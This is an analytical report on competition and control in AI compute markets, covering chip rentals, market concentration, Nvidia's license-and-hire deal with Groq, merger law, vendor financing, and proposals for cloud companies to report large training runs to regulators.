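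Belfield proposes a much larger project, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would jointly carry out frontier training runs. He argues that this could be more legitimate and secure than separate efforts by companies or single countries. He estimates that a frontier run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, many times the €30 billion the EU hopes to raise for all seven gigafactories. Small firms could not pay for a meaningful share of such a project, so their access to its chips or models would depend on terms set by the governments and companies that funded it.

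## Effects on competition

There are two opposing views of how rentals, licenses and partnerships affect competition in AI. One is that they make entry cheaper. A developer can rent chips for a few months instead of spending years and billions of dollars on data centers, and a chip buyer can license a design instead of hiring hundreds of engineers. OpenAI and Anthropic became leading developers largely on other companies' chips, and both now compete with their suppliers.

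In the other account, suppliers decide who succeeds. A cloud company often sells its own AI products while renting computing power to competing developers. It sets the prices they pay, chooses who gets chips in a shortage, can see how fast they grow and sometimes obtains their technology. If it uses these advantages to favor its own products, new firms can enter the market but will struggle to compete with it. FTC staff raised similar concerns about OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships with cloud companies.

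Both accounts predict that many developers will rent from a few suppliers, so that fact alone settles nothing. They differ in the predictions below.

| Evidence | If rentals open the market | If suppliers exploit their position | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets chips in a shortage | Outside customers who pay as much as others | The supplier's own teams and partners | Cloud companies favored their own use and large customers |
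| Prices and terms | They depend on volume and credit | They are worse for the supplier's competitors | Most contracts are secret |
| What happens to successful customers | They stay independent and add suppliers | They sell out or stay tied | OpenAI and Anthropic added suppliers; SpaceX bought Cursor |
| Use of customers' information | The supplier keeps it from its product teams | It helps the supplier's own products | At least one cloud company planned to train models on its partner's output |

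Order size could explain why large customers got chips first, so the first row does not yet favor either account. A better test would compare customers of similar size and creditworthiness during the shortage of October 2026. If those that competed with their supplier waited longer or paid more, that would be strong evidence of favoritism. The cloud companies hold the records of wait times and prices, and a regulator would probably have to demand them.

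### Concentration at each layer

One way to compare concentration across the layers of the AI supply chain is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared percentage market shares. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu compiled the following values as of July 2026, though most of the underlying market shares are from 2025.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
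|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (largest company) | About 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% (largest company) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Most advanced lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | About 10,000 |

Akimitsu gives no concentration index for AI chips but puts the leading company's share at about 86%. The index is the sum of the companies' squared percentage shares, so it must be at least 86², or about 7,400.

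The cloud index of 1,410 looks low for a market in which three companies hold 63%. The index squares each company's share, so those three would contribute 1,323 points if each held 21%, and smaller companies add very little. Seven companies of equal size would produce about the same index.

The two lowest figures have weaknesses. The cloud figure estimates computing capacity from revenue for all cloud infrastructure, including ordinary websites and databases. The model figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many companies' models. These customers can switch models easily, so the figure probably understates concentration among businesses that buy from one developer.

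The result also depends on how the analyst defines the market. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure. Those two shares alone give an index of 1,800 to 3,200.

### Why customers can depend on one supplier

A market-wide concentration index averages over customers with very different choices. Suppose ten cloud companies have equal market shares, which gives an index of 1,000. A startup needs 2,000 linked chips next month, and only two of the companies have that many free. For this startup, the market has two sellers and an index of 5,000.

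The startup's choices narrow again once it has adapted its software to a supplier. If it pays $10 million a year and moving would cost $3 million, the supplier can raise the price by almost 30% for a year and moving still won't save the startup money that year. The CMA found that fewer than 1% of UK cloud customers switched supplier each year. Some may have stayed because they were satisfied, but the low rate suggests that competition for new customers does little to protect existing ones.

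Competing products may also depend on the same supplier. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that several AI models can run on one company's cloud or chips, so a customer who changes models may still depend on the same infrastructure. The index also leaves out ownership links. It counts CoreWeave and Nebius as separate competitors, although Nvidia owns shares in both and supplies their chips.

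### When refusing a rival pays

Economists call it foreclosure when a company uses a scarce input to shut out its competitors. The company can refuse to supply them, charge them more, delay their deliveries or give them older chips.

Consider a cloud company that also sells AI models and must decide whether to rent chips to a competing developer. Its gain from refusing, per chip-hour, is roughly:

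gain = d × a − (r − b)

Here r is the rent the rival would pay, b is the highest rent another customer would pay, a is the profit on the business the rival would lose without the chips, and d is the share of that business that would move to the cloud company's own product.

Foreclosure, or refusing to rent chips to a rival, is most tempting during shortages, when developers have the fewest alternatives. Suppose the rival offers $4, the profit at stake on its business is $3, and a fifth of that business would move to the cloud company if it refused. In a shortage, another customer will pay $3.90 for the chips, so the company loses 10 cents in rent but gains 60 cents in profit, leaving it 50 cents ahead. In a slump, the next customer pays only $2, so refusing the rival costs the company $1.40 overall. The rival can also find chips elsewhere more easily in a slump, so it may lose no business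 at all.

One reply, associated with economists at the University of Chicago, is that a chip monopolist does not need to exclude its customers. If developers cannot do without its chips, it can leave model development to whichever developer does it best and charge nearly everything the chips are worth. Another reply is that a company making both chips and models may charge less than two separate companies that each add a markup.

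A supplier has more reason to exclude other firms when it cannot charge the full value of its input, or when it expects a customer to become a competing supplier. For example, Anthropic's use of Google's TPUs helps Google demonstrate a chip that competes with Nvidia's. A monopolist might accept lower profits today to prevent such competition.

Recent rentals offer some evidence that suppliers do not refuse outright to rent computing power to competitors. SpaceX rents to Anthropic and Google, and Google rents TPUs to Anthropic and reportedly to Meta, although all of these companies develop AI models. This evidence is weaker for small developers, who cannot offer a supplier billions of dollars in rent. It also does not rule out subtler pressure, since SpaceX can end its contracts with 90 days' notice.

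### Nvidia's deal with Groq

Nvidia's agreement with the startup Groq shows that a license can also remove a competitor. Groq designed inference chips that it calls language processing units. These chips keep a model's data in very fast on-chip memory, so they can produce answers with little delay and do not need HBM. In September 2025, investors valued Groq at $6.9 billion.

On December 24, 2025, Nvidia and Groq announced a license-and-hire deal, in which a firm licenses a rival's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. Nvidia's license is nonexclusive, so Groq may license the same technology to others. Groq founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra and other employees moved to Nvidia, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement*.

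Early press reports put the price at $20 billion, but Nvidia's annual report lists $13 billion at closing and $4 billion more within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The remaining $3 billion may be pay for the employees who moved, which accountants usually record separately, but neither company has confirmed this. By late July 2026, Nvidia had less than $1 billion left to pay.

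Nvidia accounted for the deal much like a takeover. It recorded $2.5 billion of the price as technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of identifiable assets. About 85% of the recorded value was therefore for things other than the technology. US accounting rules allow a company to record goodwill only when it acquires a business, and goodwill includes the value of a trained workforce.

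#### What remained of Groq

After its deal with Nvidia, which paid Groq's investors in cash, Groq continued under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and kept its cloud service, GroqCloud. Six months later, Groq sought another $650 million from existing investors, two of whom guaranteed the round, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia paid Groq $20 billion and took its top engineers*. Jungco (2026), in *Groq Raises $650M to Expand AI Inference Cloud After Nvidia Deal*, reports that Groq confirmed the funding on June 22.

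Groq is still a sizable business. StorageNewsletter's *Groq Raises $650M to Scale Its AI Inference Cloud Business* lists 13 data centers and more than five million developers, and Groq aims to expand to 200 megawatts by 2027. But Groq, which once offered an alternative to Nvidia's chips, is becoming a customer for them as it plans to install Nvidia's Groq-based LPX racks.

The deal also brought Groq's technology to more customers. Nvidia announced the LPX in March 2026, less than three months after the agreement, and had it in full production by August. Groq might have needed years to reach similar volumes without Nvidia's manufacturing contracts and sales force. But buyers lost a company that could have competed with Nvidia on price and design.

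#### The senators' questions and the federal inquiry

In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter dated March 19, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the deal. They wanted to know:

- why Nvidia had not simply bought Groq, and whether it had chosen the structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny
- which assets and what share of Groq's workforce it had taken or would take
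- who would own Groq's chip technology, and whether other companies could still license it

The senators argued that the nonexclusive license meant little, because Groq could not keep improving its designs without the people who had left. They also cited a report that the deal had ended talks between Groq and OpenAI, which later agreed to use three gigawatts of Nvidia's inference capacity. The Groq deal narrowed OpenAI's options but did not eliminate them, because OpenAI had agreed in January 2026 to buy 750 megawatts of capacity from Cerebras, another maker of fast inference chips.

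Nvidia replied publicly that it had not acquired Groq, which remained a separate business, according to Barchart. In September the New York Times reported that the Justice Department had opened an investigation soon after the deal and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) adds that the department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to undo the deal. An Nvidia spokesperson said the Groq story showed the American system working to "promote innovation, reward entrepreneurs, and benefit consumers."

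Nvidia has made similar deals with other startups. It licensed Enfabrica's technology for connecting large groups of AI chips and hired the startup's chief executive in September 2025. It also paid the AI developer Poolside $6 billion for a license and hired 109 of its staff. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* argues that this pattern may matter more to regulators than any one transaction. Repeated deals with the same structure are harder to explain by one startup's circumstances, although Nvidia could also be using them to hire engineers quickly without taking on whole companies.

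### AMD's partnership with Cerebras

AMD met the same technical need without taking over a competitor's staff. During inference, chips first process the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic that can be done in parallel. They then generate the answer one token at a time, a stage usually limited by memory speed. A system can therefore use GPUs for the prompt and chips with very fast memory for the answer.

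AMD (2026) announced a partnership with Cerebras on July 23 under which AMD's GPUs and Cerebras's chips will divide the work this way. Cerebras plans to install AMD's Helios racks in its own data centers and offer the combined service through its cloud in the second half of 2026. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode*, contrasts this partnership with Nvidia's purchase of Groq's technology.

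| | Nvidia–Groq | AMD–Cerebras |
|---|---|---|
| What the larger company gets | A license, the founder and many engineers | A partner's chips for one stage of inference |
| The smaller company's chip business | Much of its team now works for Nvidia | It keeps its team and its own chips |
| What customers can buy | Groq's technology in Nvidia's products | The combined system, or either company's chips separately |

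The AMD deal shows that a large company can combine the two kinds of chip without absorbing its partner, which keeps two independent chip designers in the market. Nvidia can argue that a single engineering team will integrate the chips better. The companies have not yet published enough customer results to compare the two approaches. Partnerships can also turn into takeovers, as Cursor's did within four months.

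### How merger law treats deals without shares

US law requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before large acquisitions of shares or assets, then usually wait 30 days. The basic threshold was $126.4 million when Nvidia signed the Groq deal and rose to $133.9 million in 2026. An exclusive license can count as an asset because it gives the buyer rights that nobody else may use. A nonexclusive license normally does not, and neither does hiring. Barchart reports that nobody filed the Groq deal for review.

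A federal regulation, which the senators cited in their letter, limits this loophole. If companies structure a deal to avoid filing, the agencies must disregard that structure and apply the law "to the substance of the transaction." To invoke the rule, the Justice Department would have to show that Nvidia in substance acquired Groq's business and that it chose the deal's structure to avoid filing.

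A fine alone would hardly deter Nvidia. The maximum is about $53,000 a day, so a year-long violation would cost about $19 million, or 0.1% of the $17 billion price. A finding against Nvidia would matter more if it forced companies to file future license-and-hire deals before completing them.

The agencies can also challenge a deal that required no filing. The Clayton Act, the main US merger statute, prohibits acquisitions of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition, even if the buyer does not gain control of a company. The department would then have to prove likely harm to competition, which is harder than proving a missed filing.

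#### The UK tests

The CMA can review a deal only if it creates a "relevant merger situation." Two businesses must come under common ownership or control, and the deal must also be large enough or have a strong enough connection to the UK. Since January 2025 a deal has met this size requirement in any of three cases:

- The target has more than £100 million in UK turnover. The previous figure was £70 million.
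- The deal increases the companies' combined share of a UK product or service to 25% or more, or adds to a share already that high. At least one of them must have over £10 million in UK turnover.
- One company has at least 33% of a UK market and over £350 million in UK turnover, and the other has a link to the UK.

Control can exist without majority ownership. The lowest level of control under UK merger law is "material influence," the ability to affect another company's commercial policy but not dictate it. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) normally expects to find material influence when an investor has more than 25% of the votes. It may also examine stakes of 15% or more, and sometimes smaller ones. It considers board seats, contracts and financial dependence as well, so a supplier of scarce computing power could in principle have material influence without owning any voting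 shares.

The table shows how the CMA applied these tests to AI deals.

| Deal | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | May 2024: no relevant merger situation | Microsoft had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft–Inflection | September 2024: relevant merger situation, but cleared | Inflection was not a strong competitor |
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024: no relevant merger situation | Anthropic's UK business was too small |
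| Google–Anthropic | November 2024: no relevant merger situation | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025: no relevant merger situation | Microsoft had material influence but had not gained control |

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. It could have reviewed a more recent move from influence to control, but found that no such move had occurred. In January 2025, during the review, the companies loosened their exclusive arrangement, which made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft's computing power. The CMA stressed that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

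Microsoft–Inflection is the closest precedent for Nvidia–Groq. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including two of its founders, and took a nonexclusive license to its models. The CMA decided that the team and its know-how amounted to a business that had moved to Microsoft. The Next Web suggests that neither a license nor hiring would count on its own as a merger under EU law. However, in 2024 the European Commission considered the combination a merger in Microsoft's case, before dropping the matter because it lacked jurisdiction.

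These precedents make it hard to argue that license-and-hire deals always fall outside merger law, but they do not show that an authority would have blocked the Nvidia–Groq deal. Inflection was a minor competitor in AI models, whereas Nvidia hired a promising design team in a market it already dominates.

#### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Britain has become more cautious about intervening. In January 2025 the government replaced the CMA's chair and pressed it to do more for economic growth. A year later, the government consulted on making the material influence and share tests more predictable. A narrower definition of material influence would make it harder for the CMA to review partnerships based on computing contracts.

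US agencies have moved to scrutinize license-and-hire deals more closely. In January 2026 the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would review them. The next month, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal urged the FTC and the Justice Department to block or reverse any that broke the law. The Justice Department's Groq investigation suggests that others share the senators' concern, but it has not yet produced a public ruling on how the law applies.

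### Whether Nvidia's financing helps competition

Nvidia's support for neoclouds can increase competition among cloud companies while strengthening Nvidia's position in chips. With that support, a neocloud that could not otherwise borrow can offer developers an alternative to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If it fills its data center with Nvidia chips, it may also increase concentration in the AI chip market, which is already much more concentrated than cloud computing.

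Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows that its shares in other companies, including neoclouds and AI developers, rose in value from about $40 billion in January 2026 to about $96 billion in late July. About $24 billion of the increase came from gains on its holdings. By late July, Nvidia had also committed to invest another $25 billion. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) describes more than $70 billion of spending on shares of partners and customers in the year to January 2026. This appears to overstate the amount, because the $40.6 billion of marketable securities in Bloomberg's breakdown would include bonds.

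Nvidia received warrants, which give it the right to buy shares, in return for guaranteeing $3.5 billion of neoclouds' leases. It can therefore profit from a neocloud's growth both as its chip supplier and as an investor. The partners put $712 million in escrow to reduce Nvidia's risk.

Financing can tie a neocloud to Nvidia even without an exclusive contract. Suppose Nvidia's backing lets the neocloud borrow $50,000 for a chip and its share of the server at 7% instead of 10%. Over four annual payments, the total cost falls from about $63,100 to $59,000. A competing chip of equal value, financed at 10%, would have to be about 6% cheaper to match that. If banks won't lend without Nvidia's backing, a rival can hardly win the order by cutting its price.

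Competitors can respond with their own financial offers. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares, which OpenAI earns partly by deploying up to six gigawatts of AMD chips. Few smaller chip companies have shares valuable enough to make such an offer. Vendor finance may therefore protect both AMD and Nvidia from competition by newer chip designers.

An investment by Nvidia does not always keep a neocloud from buying other chips. Crusoe, a neocloud that Nvidia has invested in, said in 2025 that it would buy about $400 million of AMD's chips. One example cannot show how common this is, and Nvidia may have more influence over a neocloud that needs Nvidia's guarantee to borrow. Contracts that penalized the use of other chips would be clear evidence that Nvidia ties its support to the use of its own chips, as would a sharp fall in neoclouds' purchases from other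 chipmakers after they received that support.

Nvidia also plans to bring in outside lenders. In August 2026 it announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone and three other financial firms to set up independent financing platforms, which it expects to raise over $500 billion for computing. If these platforms also lend against AMD's chips or Google's TPUs, they could help neoclouds choose among suppliers. If they lend only against Nvidia's chips, a competing chipmaker will need to find customers who can pay with their own money or arrange credit on a similar scale.

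## Who controls frontier-scale training capacity

Five companies own most of the world's AI chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the most capable models, own almost none. Developers that rent chips depend on the chips' owners, the owners' suppliers and the governments that regulate both for what they can do with their computing power.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of these came from its own TPUs. The other four companies relied mostly on Nvidia.

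No public register of chip owners exists, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. It estimates how many chips each designer sold, using reported revenue and average prices, then divides Nvidia's chips among the buyers. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, and analysts have estimated each company's share of that half. Epoch AI compares the results with the companies' capital spending and adjusts for the 5% to 10% discount that hyperscalers appear to get. It assigns all TPUs made through 2025 to Google.

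An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the five companies' share at about two-thirds of the world total, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The revised estimate is a few points higher for both dates, so it still shows the share rising. But four points of the world total is more than 800,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, owned.

The data also have gaps. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, which are few compared with Google's and Amazon's. It has no full breakdown of the roughly one-quarter of Nvidia's compute that belongs to smaller owners. It counts a chip when the designer records the sale, which can be months before the chip runs. And it informally assigns jointly owned data centers to the company that seems to control them.

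Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rented abroad. Epoch AI estimates separately that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025. Legal sales of Nvidia chips there since 2022 come to about 400,000, so smuggling may have supplied more than legal sales did.

The total is growing fast, but later figures don't identify who owns the additions. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's July 2026 count of more than 60 very large data centers, running or under construction. Together they represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million, compared with the 20 million that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025.

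### How much the leading developers use

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 of the compute that five leading developers used for research, training and inference (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, September 2026).

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented |
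| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own data centers |

OpenAI's figure has the best support among the companies that rent. OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and Epoch AI used that to estimate its number of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave almost the same number, 1.64 million. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker because the main source is a memo to investors from OpenAI, a competitor, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts.

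It is hard to estimate how much of Google's and Meta's compute goes to their AI laboratories. Google has said that about half of its machine learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the total. The plausible range is a third to two-thirds.

The five developers' medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and the five developers used 38% of them. If installation takes two quarters, only about 12 million were running, and the share was about 51%. It is therefore likely, but not certain, that the five used less than half. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) similarly concluded in May that they probably did.

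The rest of the world's AI chips are used for many other tasks. Meta and Google use many of theirs to choose which posts, videos and advertisements to show. Other companies use theirs to train smaller language models, run models that anyone can download, or work on video, biology and robotics.

### What is left to rent

On these figures, about 10 million H100-equivalents were running outside the five developers at the end of 2025. According to Our World in Data, the largest training run in Epoch AI's database used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. That would take about 660 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. To match it in three months, a new competitor would need about 300,000 H100s, or 3% of the 10 million.

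It is hard to find 300,000 chips that are free at the same time and linked by a fast network. Colossus 1, an xAI data center in Memphis, has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and Anthropic rented the whole site in May 2026. An owner that uses its chips for advertising has little reason to free up a data center for a newcomer unless the rent exceeds what the advertising earns.

The share left for others may also shrink. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI illustrates what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% between them and both kept up that pace:

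share after t years = 20% × (4 / 3)^t

They would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration. It expects growth to slow at some point because spending on AI data centers was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

Spending in 2026 has followed the steeper path so far. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on this growth. If so, smaller renters can expect the two companies to keep outbidding them whenever chips are scarce. Rents fell in November 2026, which gave those renters some relief, and a longer slump would leave much more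 capacity on the market.

### Four powers over capacity

Ownership figures count each chip under one company, but several parties can decide what happens to it. The table separates four powers over chips and compares a developer that owns its chips with one that rents them and one that licenses a chip design.

| Power | Developer owns chips | Developer rents chips | Developer licenses a design |
|---|---|---|---|
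| Allocating new chips | The chip designer chooses among buyers | The cloud company chooses among customers | The foundry and the packaging and memory suppliers choose among orders |
| Ending or repricing the deal | Nobody, unless the developer defaults on a loan | Either side, as far as the contract allows | The licensor can withhold support and later designs |
| Seeing the workload | The developer only | The cloud company sees at least how much the customer uses | The developer only, though a royalty contract reveals how many chips it makes |
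| Ordering access stopped | The government where the chips are; the US can also block new supplies | The same governments, and the cloud company's home government | The same governments as for an owner, and any with authority over the foundry |

#### Allocating new chips

A developer that buys chips still depends on which customers the seller chooses to supply, as Nvidia's support for neoclouds shows. Even a company that designs its own chips can run short of them. Epoch AI quotes an industry analyst who believes Google had to buy large numbers of Nvidia GPUs because it could not get enough of its own TPUs to fill its data centers.

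A developer that rents chips depends on a supplier that may want them for itself. Anthropic warned in the October 2026 prospectus for its stock market listing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs," according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Companies have to disclose such risks before they sell shares, so the warning is not evidence that a supplier has done this to Anthropic.

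Anthropic has tried to bypass the companies it rents computing power from by ordering TPUs through Broadcom, Google's design partner. It placed $21 billion of orders in late 2025 and early 2026. Broadcom aimed to deliver one gigawatt of TPUs in 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is about 600,000 chips, or 10% to 20% of that year's expected TPU production. Anthropic may not own the chips it ordered. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes a separate financing company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The financing company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

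#### Ending or repricing a contract

The contract between SpaceX and Anthropic is the best-documented example of a computing provider's power to end a rental. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May 2026 that his company had asked for the short term. In June, SpaceX described a deal worth $1.25 billion a month that either side could have ended by early November. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), by October Anthropic had reported two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. The earliest possible notice dates were January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other.

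The new terms give Anthropic a few more months of certainty. But $3.1 billion a month is $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter. SpaceX also develops competing models, and from January it can threaten to give notice unless Anthropic pays more. Anthropic can make the same threat to seek a lower price if rents keep falling.

Most of Anthropic's other deals bind it for much longer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure, while its own customers can leave at any time. Some of the planned capacity may never arrive. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, reports $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals,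 or that include rights to terminate.

A licensee is safer in this respect. Hygon, for example, kept its processor design after AMD withdrew its support.

#### Seeing the workload

A cloud company has to know how many chips a customer uses and for how long in order to bill them. It can usually also measure power use and network traffic, which help distinguish a large training run from inference. Whether it can read the customer's code and data depends on the contract and on encryption.

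Usage records alone can be valuable to a competitor. A sudden reservation of 100,000 linked chips suggests that a new model is coming, and steady growth in inference shows how well the last one is selling. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its suppliers could "gain insight" into its business and compute needs and use that insight in their own plans. One cloud company in the FTC's study also received weekly data on its partner's revenue.

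When a developer uses several suppliers, each supplier sees only part of its computing work. Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns its work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at different cloud companies. The software also makes it easier to move work when a supplier raises its price.

#### Ordering access stopped

Governments have more control over rented chips than over chips already sold. Heim and Egan point out in their policy comment *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that an exporting country can choose where a chip first goes but has no direct control over where it goes next. A cloud company, by contrast, can block customers by country for as long as it runs the machines. The smuggling estimates support the first point, and Oracle's reported decision to drop its lease with Tencent after US officials objected supports the second.

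When a firm uses a licensed or in-house chip design, governments can intervene most easily at the foundry. But when the US ordered TSMC to stop some shipments to China in 2024, it could not recover the dies Huawei already had.

The US government has the widest reach because all five hyperscalers are American, as are Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Other governments can regulate data centers on their own territory. Malaysia, for instance, could close a site but could not make Nvidia replace the chips.

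### Cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries

Some researchers want governments to use this control to oversee AI development. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that companies supplying compute should act as intermediaries between regulators and developers. They would protect models and infrastructure from theft, keep records, check what customers do and enforce the rules. In practice, this could work as follows:

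1. Before renting out a large block of chips, the cloud company verifies who the customer is and who owns it.
2. It records how many chips the customer uses and for how long.
3. It estimates from these records whether the customer is training a model and how many operations the job has taken.
4. If the job passes a legal threshold, the company reports it to the regulator.
5. If the customer breaks the rules, the company suspends its access.

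President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. A customer using H100s at 40% of peak speed would reach it after about 70 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. A cloud company could calculate this from its billing records without reading the customer's code. Training GPT-6 Astra took more than nine times the threshold number of operations.

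The US has never put the full proposal into force. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed rules on identifying foreign cloud customers, when officials worried that customers could use American data centers for cyberattacks or to build dangerous AI systems, as ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* recounts. President Trump revoked Biden's order a year later, before the department had finished the rules. The November 2026 rule on remote access brings back a narrow version, because data center operators must now know whether their large customers have Chinese parent companies.

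Regulating AI through computing power is attractive because regulators would have few companies to deal with. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI together own about 78% of the world's AI compute. According to an article in Lawfare, large-scale computing is also easy to detect, so regulators could learn who is developing powerful AI and how. They could learn of a training run while it is under way, whereas most other checks start with a finished model.

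The proposal works less well where the cloud company and the developer are the same business. DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and xAI account for 52% of the compute that the five leading developers used, nearly all of it on their parent companies' chips. Google, for example, would have to report on itself. Regulators would need inspectors or outside auditors for these companies. Otherwise, the rules would weigh most heavily on developers that rent computing power. The cloud companies or the regulator would also have to combine the companies' records to catch a training run split among several clouds.

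Closer checks would also intrude on customers. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) finds that constitutional protections of privacy and free speech could be at risk if the US government made cloud companies hand over encrypted data or build ways to decrypt it. She compares the idea to earlier fights over encryption backdoors. Her objection is much weaker against a report of chip-hours, which contains nothing from the customer's files.

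Cloud companies can also suspend customers. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, after press reports that the unit used Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. The case suggests that a cloud company can enforce rules without reading a customer's data. The problem is that it also seems able to do so on its own decision, with no court or regulator involved.

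If the customer were a competing AI developer, the cloud company could profit from a suspension. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring a government order before any suspension, giving the customer a quick appeal, and keeping the compliance records away from the cloud company's product teams. These safeguards would do less for foreign developers. A French or Indian developer that rents from a large American cloud company would depend on decisions by a US agency that has little reason to consider the developer's interests.

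The case for requiring cloud companies to keep records is therefore stronger than the case for requiring them to cut off customers. Record keeping would add little to what these companies already know about their customers, but it would give regulators information that they now get mainly from voluntary disclosures, leaks and estimates such as Epoch AI's. A duty to cut off customers would give the same few companies real power, so it needs stronger evidence that a particular kind of training is dangerous.

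### How many developers have trained frontier models on rented chips

Three developers outside the hyperscalers have clearly trained frontier models on other companies' chips, as one would expect if rentals and partnerships spread control of training capacity.

| Developer | Rented from | What it gave up | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, later also Oracle, CoreWeave and others | A stake of about 25%, rights to its technology and a share of its revenue | Independent; rents almost all its compute |
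| Anthropic | Amazon and Google, later also Microsoft, SpaceX and CoreWeave | Nonvoting shares, part of its margin on sales through cloud partners, and very large spending commitments | Independent; rents, and has begun leasing dedicated sites |
| xAI | Oracle, for Grok 2 in 2024 | Rental fees | Part of SpaceX; owns data centers and rents some of them out |

The list could be slightly longer. Moonshot may belong on it, but the public does not know how much compute Kimi K3 took or who owned the chips. Cursor got access to frontier-scale capacity but soon became part of SpaceX. According to Our World in Data, the seven largest known training runs all belong to firms in the same small group: OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic may be missing only because about half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no compute estimate.

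The independent companies Anthropic and OpenAI are still a substantial addition to a field that would otherwise consist of Google, Meta and xAI, especially as the two now lead it. They also gained influence over their suppliers as they grew. But both made their first large deals years ago, when a frontier model cost far less to train. To match GPT-6 Astra, a startup renting H100s at October's price of $2.74 an hour would need about $1.8 billion for the final training run, plus money for staff and experiments.

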